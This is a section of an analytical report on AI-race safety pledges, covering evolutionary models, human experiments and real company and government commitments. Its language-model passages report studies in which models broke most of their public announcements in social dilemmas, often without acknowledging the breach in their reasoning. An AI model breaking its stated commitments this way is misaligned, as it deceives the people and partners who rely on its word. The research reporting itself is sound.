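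Models of public goods games suggest when a lower threshold is enough. Each member of a group can contribute to a common pot, which grows by a fixed factor and is then split equally among all members, including those who contributed nothing. Suppose there are six players and each can contribute 1. If the pot triples, three contributors get back 1.5 each, so they gain even if the other three contribute nothing. If the pot grows by only half, four contributors break even, and five are needed for contributors to gain.

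In *Evolution of commitment and level of participation in public goods games*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2017) let players propose an agreement that goes ahead only if a minimum number of the group commits. When arranging the agreement reduced a player's payoff by little compared with cooperating, proposals became common and cooperation was high. The best minimum was higher when the dilemma was harsher and when arranging the agreement reduced payoffs more.

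In *Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?* (2015), the same researchers had compared two responses to people who won't commit. Players could abandon the project unless everyone agreed, or go ahead and pay to limit what outsiders got from it. Both worked, but restricting outsiders was generally better, especially in large groups, where a single refusal would otherwise stop the project. In *Commitment to Cooperation and Peer Punishment*, by Sasaki and colleagues (2015), players who committed paid a deposit and got it back only if they cooperated and also punished both free-riders and people who hadn't committed.

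These results don't carry over easily to the AI race. An outsider in a public goods game shares a benefit that the others still enjoy, but an UNSAFE outsider in the race leaves the signatories with no prize. At a disaster risk of 0.6, it averages 60 a round against five SAFE signatories. An agreement among five of six developers is therefore worthless to the five unless they can hold the sixth back. Slowing it down for refusing to sign amounts to punishing every unsafe developer, which brings back over-regulation in the innovation zone. Signatories could instead share safety tools or research only with each other. This would make signing more attractive without slowing anyone down, but it helps only if the shared work saves signatories enough time to offset the outsider's speed advantage.

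Some outsiders, however, are too far behind to be a threat. An outsider that skips every precaution and works 1.5 times as fast as a SAFE developer still can't win if it has more than 1.5 times as much work left. So the pledge needs to include only the developers close enough to catch up, which could be far fewer than the whole industry. The group would have to review its membership during the race, since a new method might let a distant rival catch up.

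Developers can also save some of the setup cost by choosing whom to approach. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (Pereira, Han and Lopes, 2021) summarises models in which players who can recognise a partner's intentions avoid making costly agreements with likely free-riders. These players need formal agreements mainly when they can't judge intentions confidently enough. Most rival AI companies are probably in that position.

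### Agreements on who does what

Safety pledges commit everyone to do the same thing. Some other agreements assign the parties different roles, and the parties may disagree about who gets the better one. In *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments*, two firms choose between a more and a less profitable technology. In one example, if they choose differently, the firm with the more profitable technology earns 5 and the other earns 1. If both choose the same technology, they compete for the same customers, and each earns less than it would if only it had chosen that technology.

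A fair agreement makes the firm with the better technology compensate the other. With a setup cost of 1, paid by the proposer, each ends up with 2.5. Such agreements help most in a highly competitive market. In the same example, proposing them is a successful strategy as long as two firms that choose the same technology each keep less than about 58 per cent of the revenue they would have earned alone. If they keep more, the agreement adds little and can lower average earnings.

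With five firms, the usefulness of an agreement depended on how many could use the better technology before they started to hurt each other. Agreements were most useful when this number was in the middle, because the group then needed a mix of technologies. If all five could use the better technology without loss, they did not need an agreement.

Free-riding on the setup cost gets worse quickly as groups grow. In the five-firm version, when two firms can use the better technology, proposers can resist firms that refuse every agreement as long as the setup cost is below 12. They can resist firms that accept agreements but never pay to arrange them only if it is below 1.05. The first limit is N × H_N times the second, the same expression that governs safe conduct in the N-developer race. This ratio is 3 for two firms and 11.4 for five. Asking every member for an equal share of the cost, which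 already helped with two firms, is therefore much more important in a larger group.

*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* applied Han's fixed budget to the two-firm version. Its abstract reports that rewards consistently beat punishments, but the detailed results are mixed. When the better technology earned 5 and the other earned 1, punishments usually did slightly better, by up to 7.5 percentage points. When the better technology earned 2, rewards did better over most of the range, by up to 31 points, but punishments did better in parts of it, by up to 11 points.

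The division of the budget also had different effects in the two cases. In the first, taking money away from compliance reduced coordination under rewards. In the second, rewards stayed effective until about 90 per cent of the budget went to joining. The paper attributes this to firms in the first case already having strong incentives to coordinate, but its payoffs suggest the reverse. With a setup cost of 1, a firm that keeps the better technology and refuses to pay compensation gains 2 in the first case and only 0.5 in the second. By the risk-dominance test, honest firms need about 1.5 per player in compliance incentives to hold out against such cheats in the first case and almost nothing in the second. An institution should therefore find out how tempting it is to cheat before deciding how much to spend on recruitment.

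AI developers could divide up work in this way, for example by testing for different dangers and sharing the results. Dividing up products or customers is riskier, because competition authorities usually treat such agreements between rivals as collusion.

### Firms that calculate

All these models let successful conduct spread by imitation. Economists and policy researchers have asked similar questions about companies that work out what to do from what they expect of each other. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, identified five things that make a company more likely to cooperate on safety:

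- It trusts the others to cooperate.
- It gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
- It loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- It gains little by exploiting others who cooperate.
- It loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

In this account, a company cooperates if it expects a higher payoff from doing so, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. From the payoffs of the two-developer race, one can calculate how much trust this requires. At a disaster risk of 0.9, a company should play SAFE if it thinks its rival is at least 17 per cent likely to do the same. The minimum rises to 42 per cent at a risk of 0.8 and 81 per cent at 0.7. At 0.6, no amount of trust is enough, because a company gets a higher payoff from exploiting a safe rival than from matching it.

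A pledge changes two of the five factors. A company that offers to pledge but races if its rival refuses to sign no longer loses the prize by being willing to cooperate. A penalty also reduces the gain from exploiting those who sign. If the penalty is effective and there is no setup cost, a company can therefore offer to pledge even if it hardly trusts its rival.

Askell and colleagues give trust a larger role, since in their account companies can change each other's beliefs. A company that is open about its plans and its safety work gives rivals a reason to cooperate, and their cooperation gives it a reason to continue. Distrust can reinforce itself in the same way. They therefore recommend correcting false beliefs about rivals, doing joint safety research and increasing outside oversight, as well as creating incentives to meet safety standards. Imitators in the evolutionary models have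 no beliefs, so these measures would affect them only by changing their payoffs.

The two approaches also differ on repetition. Askell and colleagues consider their one-off examples too pessimistic, because companies that interact repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against cheats. In Han's short race, retaliation comes too late. The difference is mostly in their assumptions about the race. Askell and colleagues think AI development may be a contest to stay ahead with no finish line, but accept that very rapid progress would make it more like a one-off game.

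They also think companies are less able to enforce an agreement themselves than the pledge model assumes. They contrast the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants and is generally considered more successful. One possible reason is that a government regulator backs the nuclear body and can impose meaningful sanctions.

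Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether competing firms would sign this kind of profit-sharing promise. They found that firms benefit from joining in a wide range of situations, join more often when the competition is more dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are. Danger also makes pledges more attractive in the evolutionary model. But a windfall clause by itself would do almost nothing in Han's race. If every winner gave away half the prize, SAFE and UNSAFE winnings would shrink by the same proportion, and both boundaries of the dilemma zone would move by less than 0.01. A smaller prize makes a race safer only if firms weigh it against something that doesn't shrink with it, such as the harm they would suffer from a rival's disaster.

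Fudenberg and Koh include that kind of harm, since a disaster in their model ends both firms' profits. Each firm can also change its speed at any time, and the race has no finish line. They show that when the danger is moderate, permanent restraint can hold if and only if both firms earn more when both pace themselves than when both race. The same comparison decides whether pledging spreads when the setup cost is negligible, but Fudenberg and Koh's firms need no contract or separate penalty. The threat that each would race forever if the other sped up is enough, because a firm that breaks away gains little before its rival responds.

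In their model, faster safety research can also make restraint easier to sustain, an effect that the evolutionary race does not include. Suppose the hazard is constant once capabilities get ahead of safety, and a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capabilities and fall at a rate of 1 with its rival's. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development, permanent restraint becomes possible at a hazard of 0.5, and unrestrained racing stops being an equilibrium above 1. If safety research advances at nine tenths of the maximum speed, these figures fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms give up less growth by waiting for safety to catch up. The corresponding change in Han's race would be to make precautions less time-consuming, which lowers both boundaries of the dilemma zone.

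The models differ most where the danger is high. When the danger exceeds Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, because its own pause protects it from the shared disaster. In Han's race, staying SAFE against an UNSAFE rival almost never benefits a firm. A company that believed Han's model would therefore wait for its rivals to sign, even in cases where Fudenberg and Koh's model favors slowing down alone.

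Fudenberg and Koh also find that, under some conditions, both firms can earn more by taking turns to develop than by developing only as fast as safety research advances. Each turn pushes capabilities further ahead of safety research. The firms accept the extra danger because the profits make up for it, but people outside the agreement would share the danger without the profits.

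## Experiments with people and language models

In the models, companies either copy whoever earns more or work out their best choice in advance. Experiments can test whether real players do either. Most experiments on promises use public goods games, in which players choose how much to put into a common pot. Two experiments from 2026 use games about the AI race, but neither lets players make a pledge.

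### Promises and deposits in the laboratory

People cooperate more when they can talk first, even if nothing they say binds them. Levati (2009), summarising earlier experiments, attributes this to the promises they exchange, since neither discussion nor knowing who the others are seems necessary. The evolutionary model predicts that almost nobody keeps an unenforced pledge at a disaster risk of 0.6, which is therefore probably too pessimistic about individuals. But a company under pressure from investors may feel less bound by its word than a volunteer in a laboratory.

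*The Effects of Communication and Commitment in a Public-Goods Social Dilemma* (Chen and Komorita, 1994) reports two experiments that compared several kinds of pledge with a control group that made none. Pledging raised cooperation, but the size of the effect depended on how much commitment the pledge required. The paper concludes that a pledge helps people coordinate their expectations only if it commits them to some degree.

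More commitment doesn't always help. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, strangers made public statements before each round of an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some kinds of statement had no benefit, and cooperation fell when players could publicly commit themselves to an action. Whether this applies to safety pledges probably depends on when each side becomes bound. A cheat can exploit a player who commits first, but a pledge in Han's model binds nobody until both sides have made it.

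Deposits make it costly to break a promise. In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, Cherry and McEvoy (2013) let players join an agreement by paying a deposit, which they got back only if they contributed as promised. If too few joined, everyone who had paid a deposit got it back, and the group played without an agreement. Groups achieved nearly all the possible gains from cooperating when the agreement required every player to join, but deposits worked much less well and sometimes did harm when it required only some of them.

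An earlier experiment by McEvoy (2008) produced a similar contrast. Contributions fell when members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves, partly because a worthwhile agreement then needed more members. Contributions rose substantially when everyone had to join. A safety agreement in the AI race also needs everyone to join, but in McEvoy's study the experimenters imposed the unanimity rule, and nobody could hold out for better terms.

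*When Does Informal Enforcement Work?* tested penalties in experiments where players could free-ride by staying out of an agreement or by joining and not complying. Penalties for breaking the agreement improved compliance only if players could also enforce participation. This supports the pledge model's reliance on the threat to race against anyone who won't sign. A real agreement that copied only the model's penalty for cheating would lack that threat.

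### People in the AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment. Participants were paired at random and played the role of companies, with the speeds and per-round payoffs of the original model. The race had no finishing line. It lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had moved further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied could then lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of rounds they had played UNSAFE, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

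Two players who always play SAFE average 59 points each in this game, and two who always play UNSAFE average 68(1 − p_r), where p_r is the risk of disaster. Playing SAFE earns the pair more points when p_r is above about 0.13, and by the risk-dominance test it should spread without outside help when p_r is above 0.66. The three treatments fall into the innovation zone, the dilemma zone and the compliance zone respectively.

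People's choices hardly followed the zones. From the second round on, they played UNSAFE 64 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would play UNSAFE less often at 90 than at 60, but found no difference. They added the 10 per cent treatment after seeing early results. The risk people accepted in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either.

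Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of this game, including strategies that copy the rival's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the model and reports that its main setting predicts 99, 98 and 2 per cent UNSAFE play at the three levels of risk. The model came closest to the real choices with a very low intensity of selection (β = 0.01) and frequent random changes of strategy. Weak selection alone would not undo the pledge result. At a disaster risk of 0.6 and β = 0.01, one pledger among 99 open risk-takers would still be about 20,000 times as likely to take over as one open risk-taker among 99 pledgers. Frequent random changes depart more seriously from the pledge calculation, which allows at most two strategies to exist at once.

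The experiment only partly tests the evolutionary predictions, because each person played one race and so couldn't see which behavior worked best over many races and copy it. It does show how people act before they have that experience, which the developers of a new technology may never get.

The evidence is thin for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe development. It comes from an exploratory analysis, in which being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing UNSAFE by about a third in rounds after both players had chosen SAFE. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048) in one version of the analysis and not significant (p = 0.113) in another that left out the player's opening move. But among players who had just chosen UNSAFE, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were more likely to choose it again.

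The stronger finding, that people respond to a rival's UNSAFE move with one of their own, also depends somewhat on the method. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the odds of an UNSAFE response rose by only about a third instead of nearly doubling, and the effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The smaller figure could be an underestimate because players were matched randomly, so a pair's high level of unsafe play may itself result from the two players provoking each other.

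### Will a pledger stay safe with a safe partner?

In the pledge model, honest developers play SAFE in every round as long as their partner does. People who had made no promise were much less consistent, and a partner's safe play was clearly not enough to keep them playing SAFE. The coefficients of the preregistered regression imply that, in an average pair level in the race, a player had about a 60 per cent chance of choosing UNSAFE right after both had chosen SAFE. Pairs that stayed safe for long were presumably more careful than average, and a promise might have made them more careful still.

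Occasional lapses would matter a great deal in a long race. If two honest pledgers each had a 1 per cent chance of slipping in any round, 87 per cent of their 100-round races would contain at least one violation. Under the model's rules, the first violation could trigger a penalty for the rest of the race. An agreement between real companies would therefore need a way to forgive small breaches, as in the models with apologies.

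Players also have a reason to cheat deliberately, but only once. Fernández Domingos and Han found that always playing SAFE was never an equilibrium in their game, because a rival who played UNSAFE in the first round and SAFE afterwards would finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, this rival's risk of disaster would be only about 7 per cent.

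The pledge model leaves out developers that break their pledge partway through, since its false pledgers play UNSAFE in every round. A speed penalty can deter a violation in the first round but not in the last, because the race is over before the penalty starts. With the usual 100 rounds, a developer could keep its pledge for 99, skip precautions in the final one and finish just ahead of its partner. It would win the whole prize at a hundredth of the full disaster risk. A company could do the equivalent by dropping the last safety test before a release. Deterring this takes a payment or sanction that still harms the developer after the race, or a partner that can check the work before release.

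Companies also rarely start from equal positions. If people who are behind really are more inclined to drop precautions, a company that was behind would be more tempted to break a safety pledge, even while the leader kept it, because it expected to lose the prize.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-company game, each against a copy of itself. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Over the first five rounds, people played UNSAFE 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so least often, at 17 per cent, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 (22), Claude Opus 5 (33) and GPT-5.4-nano (54). The Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

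The next table shows how unsafe play changed with the maximum disaster risk for the five models with published figures at each level. Their percentages are based on ten races per level.

| | Risk 0.1 | Risk 0.6 | Risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
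| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 played UNSAFE in nearly every round at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its overall UNSAFE rate of 33 per cent implies that it also mostly played SAFE at 60 per cent risk. Pledges are meant to produce this pattern of moving fast where the risk is low and playing safe elsewhere, but the model did so without a pledge. However, it was playing a copy of itself, so its rival was likely to make the same choice, which a company can't count on from its competitors.

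GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but people's play was more varied. Pham and colleagues sorted every player's first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while GPT-5-nano used only three in 95 per cent of its races, and the two Claude models used only two in nearly all of theirs. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but it was almost no help in predicting GPT-5-nano's.

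Pham and colleagues tested only the two OpenAI models in races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano played UNSAFE 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. In theory, safe conduct is harder to sustain with more companies, but neither model became steadily less safe as companies joined. The results are weak evidence about the effect of group size alone, because Pham and colleagues ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and larger groups also had different payoffs and longer instructions.

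The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. Changing the description of the company's executive from most cautious to most willing to take risks raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that used such a model to make decisions could largely determine its conduct by how it described the job.

A plausible choice also doesn't prove that a model has understood the game. Pham and colleagues quizzed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the main seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race in only 37 per cent of cases and the expected payoff in 17 per cent. The main seven may well do better, but the researchers didn't quiz them.

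### Language models that make promises

Other experiments let language models make promises, though not in the AI race. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models played six one-off games. The researchers assigned each model a public announcement, told it to maximise its own outcome, and then let it choose its action in private. The models broke the announcement in 57 per cent of cases on average.

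The public goods game is the closest of the six to a pledge, because every profitable breach harms the group. Each player had five tokens and announced a contribution of between zero and five. In groups of five, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke 83 per cent of their announcements, which is practically all of them except those to give nothing, which players could not gain by breaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 48 per cent, DeepSeek-v3.2 broke 21 per cent, and Qwen3-30B broke none. For most models, the written reasoning behind a breach usually showed little or no recognition that the model was breaking its announcement.

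In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models write their own announcements, since an assigned announcement isn't much of a promise. Groups of five copies of GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6 played ten rounds and saw everyone's announcements and actions after each one. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke nearly all their announcements in the first round but fewer than one in ten by the end. Llama-4-Maverick broke more than 80 per cent throughout. More honesty doesn't necessarily mean more cooperation, because a model can keep its word by announcing that it will give nothing and then giving nothing.

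In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk, which produced earnings gaps that lasted all ten rounds. Companies that sign the same loosely worded pledge could misread each other in the same way.

Agreements that change the payoffs worked better. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas. The models always defected when they played once with no agreement. Contracts and mediators were the most effective of four remedies. In a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what each does. With a mediator, players can hand over their decision. The mediator can cooperate for a player only if the others have also handed over theirs, much as a pledge takes effect only if both sides sign. Cooperation through repeated play fell sharply when partners kept changing. All four remedies produced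 more cooperation when the researchers simulated a population in which higher-earning models became more common, so self-interest reinforced the remedies.

### The missing test

These results support separate parts of the pledge model. However, participants in the two race experiments could not sign a pledge, refuse one or punish a violator, so the model's central result remains untested in a race setting. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitment among the extensions that future experiments should try.

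Their game would need only one extra stage, before the race, in which each player privately chooses whether to pledge and both then see the two answers. If both had pledged, either could penalise a violation, as in the pledge model. Other pairs would play with no pledge, with a pledge that carried no penalty, or with a penalty for every UNSAFE player. All four versions would run at low, middle and high risk. Players should also race repeatedly against new partners and see what others had earned, so that they could learn which choices earn more.

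The existing payoffs would make the low-risk part of this test too weak. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, two UNSAFE players average 61 points and two SAFE players 59. The difference is worth about four pence, and few people would refuse a pledge to gain so little. Cutting the prize from 100 points to 20 would raise the lower boundary of the dilemma zone from 0.13 to 0.32, close to where it is in the original model, and leave the upper boundary near 0.65. At the lowest risk, two UNSAFE players would then average 25 points and two SAFE players 19.

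The penalty would also have to suit a short race. With the efficient penalty from the pledge model, a player who cheated in the fifth round or later would still win almost half the time, because the game could end before the partner caught up. If the penalty stopped the cheater completely, the cheater would win only one time in five.

The model predicts that most players will decline to pledge when risk is low, but will sign and keep their word when risk is medium. If participants in an experiment signed equally often at both levels, pledges would bring back over-regulation by the participants' own choice. How participants react to a refusal would be just as informative, because the model's results depend on honest pledgers racing against anyone who won't sign.

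## What AI companies have pledged

Groups of AI companies made public safety commitments to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and in an accord with President Trump in September 2026. In December 2026, several also helped write the Dumfries House Principles, which a British foundation published with the backing of King Charles III. Most large developers also have their own safety rules. In the pledge model, a promise takes effect only if the rival makes it too, and a developer who breaks it loses speed, but none of the real pledges has either feature.

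| | Pledge in the model | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 | Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Companies' own frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Any developer in the race | Fifteen companies, in two rounds | Sixteen companies at first | Six American companies | No list of signatories | One company each |
| What they promise | SAFE in every round | Testing, security, marking AI content | Risk limits, and no development or release beyond them | Controls, checks on the controls, an auditor, a board committee | Broad values, such as human accountability | Safeguards that grow with a model's abilities |
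| Does it bind only if rivals join? | Yes | No | No | No | No | No, but some allow weaker safeguards if rivals have them |
| What it costs | ε a round, and slower development | Staff and testing | Possibly a halted model | Staff and auditors, partly in place already | Almost nothing | Delay if safeguards aren't ready |
| Who checks | The rival or an institution | Mostly the company | Mostly the company | The company's own team, board and chosen auditor | Nobody | Mostly the company |
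| What follows a breach | A loss of speed | No set penalty | No set penalty | No set penalty | No set penalty | No set penalty |

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies made the first White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test models before release with the help of outside experts, but didn't say what test result would stop a release. Their other promises included sharing information about risks, protecting their models from theft and developing ways to mark AI-generated content.

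At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Han and colleagues want pledges to produce a similar outcome, with fast development where the risk is low and restraint where it is high. But in their model nobody has to measure the risk, because developers only compare what they earn. Under the Seoul commitments, each company measures the risk of its own models and chooses the limit, so a company in a close race has a reason to set the limit high or interpret its test results leniently.

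### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord that Trump published as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies' signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

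The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, in which each company commits itself to four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or access other systems in unintended ways.
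2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and accepted that it may make sense to write the four steps into law later.

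The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They committed to this whether or not the law requires it, and none made its promise depend on what the others do. The lack of such a condition would be a serious weakness in the pledge model, where pledging spreads in the dilemma zone only if pledgers race against anyone who refuses to sign. Companies outside the accord, such as Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer, can race past signatories who keep their word, and so can a signatory that breaks its pledge.

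The six companies signed together, and some might have refused if a close rival had stayed away. In that sense, the accord was mutual when they signed it. But the published terms don't release a company from its promise if another drops out, or give it any way to respond.

The six companies also gave up little by signing. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that they had already adopted several of the practices. More importantly, the accord's four layers don't oblige a company to wait for its auditor before it releases a model. Before the meeting, some of the same executives had called for slower development at the frontier, but the accord contains no promise about speed.

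In the race model, the need for a pledge depends largely on whether precautions take time or only money. Suppose they still cost 1 a round but don't slow a developer down. A SAFE developer then ties with its rival and earns 51 a round, whatever the rival does. An UNSAFE one earns 52(1 − p_r). SAFE is therefore the better choice whenever the disaster risk, p_r, is above about 2 per cent, and a pledge would be unnecessary.

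If skipping the precautions makes a developer just 1 per cent faster, it finishes after 99 rounds instead of 100 and takes the whole prize from a SAFE rival. By the same tests as before, the dilemma zone then runs from a disaster risk of about 0.03 to 0.67. The jump is so large because the model gives everything to the winner. In a real market, a lead of a few days would be worth much less. Still, the result suggests that companies can easily promise to hire auditors and set up committees but would find it hard to promise to delay a release. The signatories' duty to fix problems could require such a delay if they interpreted it strictly.

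The accord leaves most of the checking inside each company. The company picks its own outside auditor, which reports to the company's board. The reported terms don't require anyone to publish the findings or show them to rivals, so the other five signatories have no reliable way to know whether the sixth has kept its word. In the pledge model, by contrast, the partner always sees a violation.

LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House's AI task force and the developers agreed on deadlines in December. The internal teams and the partnerships with auditors are due by 31 December 2026, and the controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. Companies therefore have to appoint the people who check the controls a month before the controls are due. The deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its promises,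 at least in form, but LaCasse adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The government announced no means of enforcement. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors, but he didn't mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC acts against deceptive business practices, so it would be the obvious agency to pursue a company that publicly promised an audit and never had one.

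Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. But Basu (2026) judges, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done. If the accord is a start, the regular meetings are probably its most useful part. The companies could use them to compare audit results and to agree on delays that each would accept if the others did, although competition law might limit what they can agree on.

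### Private agreements with the US government

Some companies have also made individual agreements with the government. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes May 2026 agreements that let officials examine new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI for security risks before release. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar agreements in 2024 and have since updated them.

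In August, the White House took a larger group of companies, including Meta, Nvidia and some smaller ones, through a draft of a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the government planned to show the terms only to a select group of companies. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy about this.

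A government that examines models before release resembles the outside institution in the pledge model more than a company's own auditor does, because it can compare several developers using the same test. But each developer in the model also has to know what its rival has agreed to. If a company can't read the terms, it can't tell whether accepting them would slow a competitor down.

### The Dumfries House Principles

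In September 2026, King Charles invited AI leaders, including Huang and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, then worked out a text with the participants in confidential talks. It published the ten principles on 4 December, when the King held a reception for the contributors at Buckingham Palace.

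It isn't clear that any company has promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, writes that the five-page document has no list of signatories. The foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), describes people from these companies and Amazon as contributors to the text and quotes George Osborne of OpenAI welcoming it, but neither would by itself commit a company to following the principles.

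Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten principles. Most have little to do with how a company develops a model, so a developer could support every one of these and still race as fast as it can. They call for a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, fulfilling work, better education, and AI that serves people and the environment.

The most specific passages concern the use of AI. According to Faisal's summary, a human must make any decision to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom. Under Thesis 9, people should also be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most important decisions about health, justice, education or security. An outsider could check whether a hospital or a court offers such an appeal. But hospitals, courts and armies would mostly be the ones providing it, and the developers who helped write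 the principles would have to do little more than put the requirement into their contracts.

The principle closest to the model's SAFE is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", but it sets no level of risk at which a company should wait. Osborne's own statement was more specific, describing a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". If developers took that literally, they would be following the rule in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where restrained firms advance only as fast as safety research does. In their model, however, a firm keeps to this pace because its rival will race if it doesn't, and nobody at Buckingham Palace threatened to do that.

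The foundation says it offers the principles as human values and limits against which people can judge their choices, and doesn't aim to prescribe a system of regulation. Thesis9 expects campaigners, journalists and regulators to quote the principles at companies whose conduct falls short. Where both racing and restraint are stable, a public statement might also lead companies to expect more restraint from each other. But a company learns little about its rivals' intentions from their support for the principles, since that support requires no sacrifice and a reckless rival would give it as readily as a careful one.

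### Companies' own frameworks

A company's safety framework sets out which model abilities the company would consider dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and which safeguards it will have in place before training or releasing a model with those abilities. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. These are unilateral pledges. Each company writes and interprets its own framework and can replace it with a new version.

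All three companies have at some point made their safeguards depend partly on their rivals:

- In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer released a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.
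- Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that some safeguards do much less for society if only one company has them, and that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.
- Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same level of ability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, it replaced its earlier promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

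The companies revise these documents often, so any of these clauses may have changed since.

A developer with such a clause resembles the honest pledger in the model, who plays SAFE only with a committed partner. Both protect themselves against being the only one to take precautions. In the model, pledging depends on this protection, so such a clause could in principle make strong safeguards more common, even though it looks like an excuse for weak ones.

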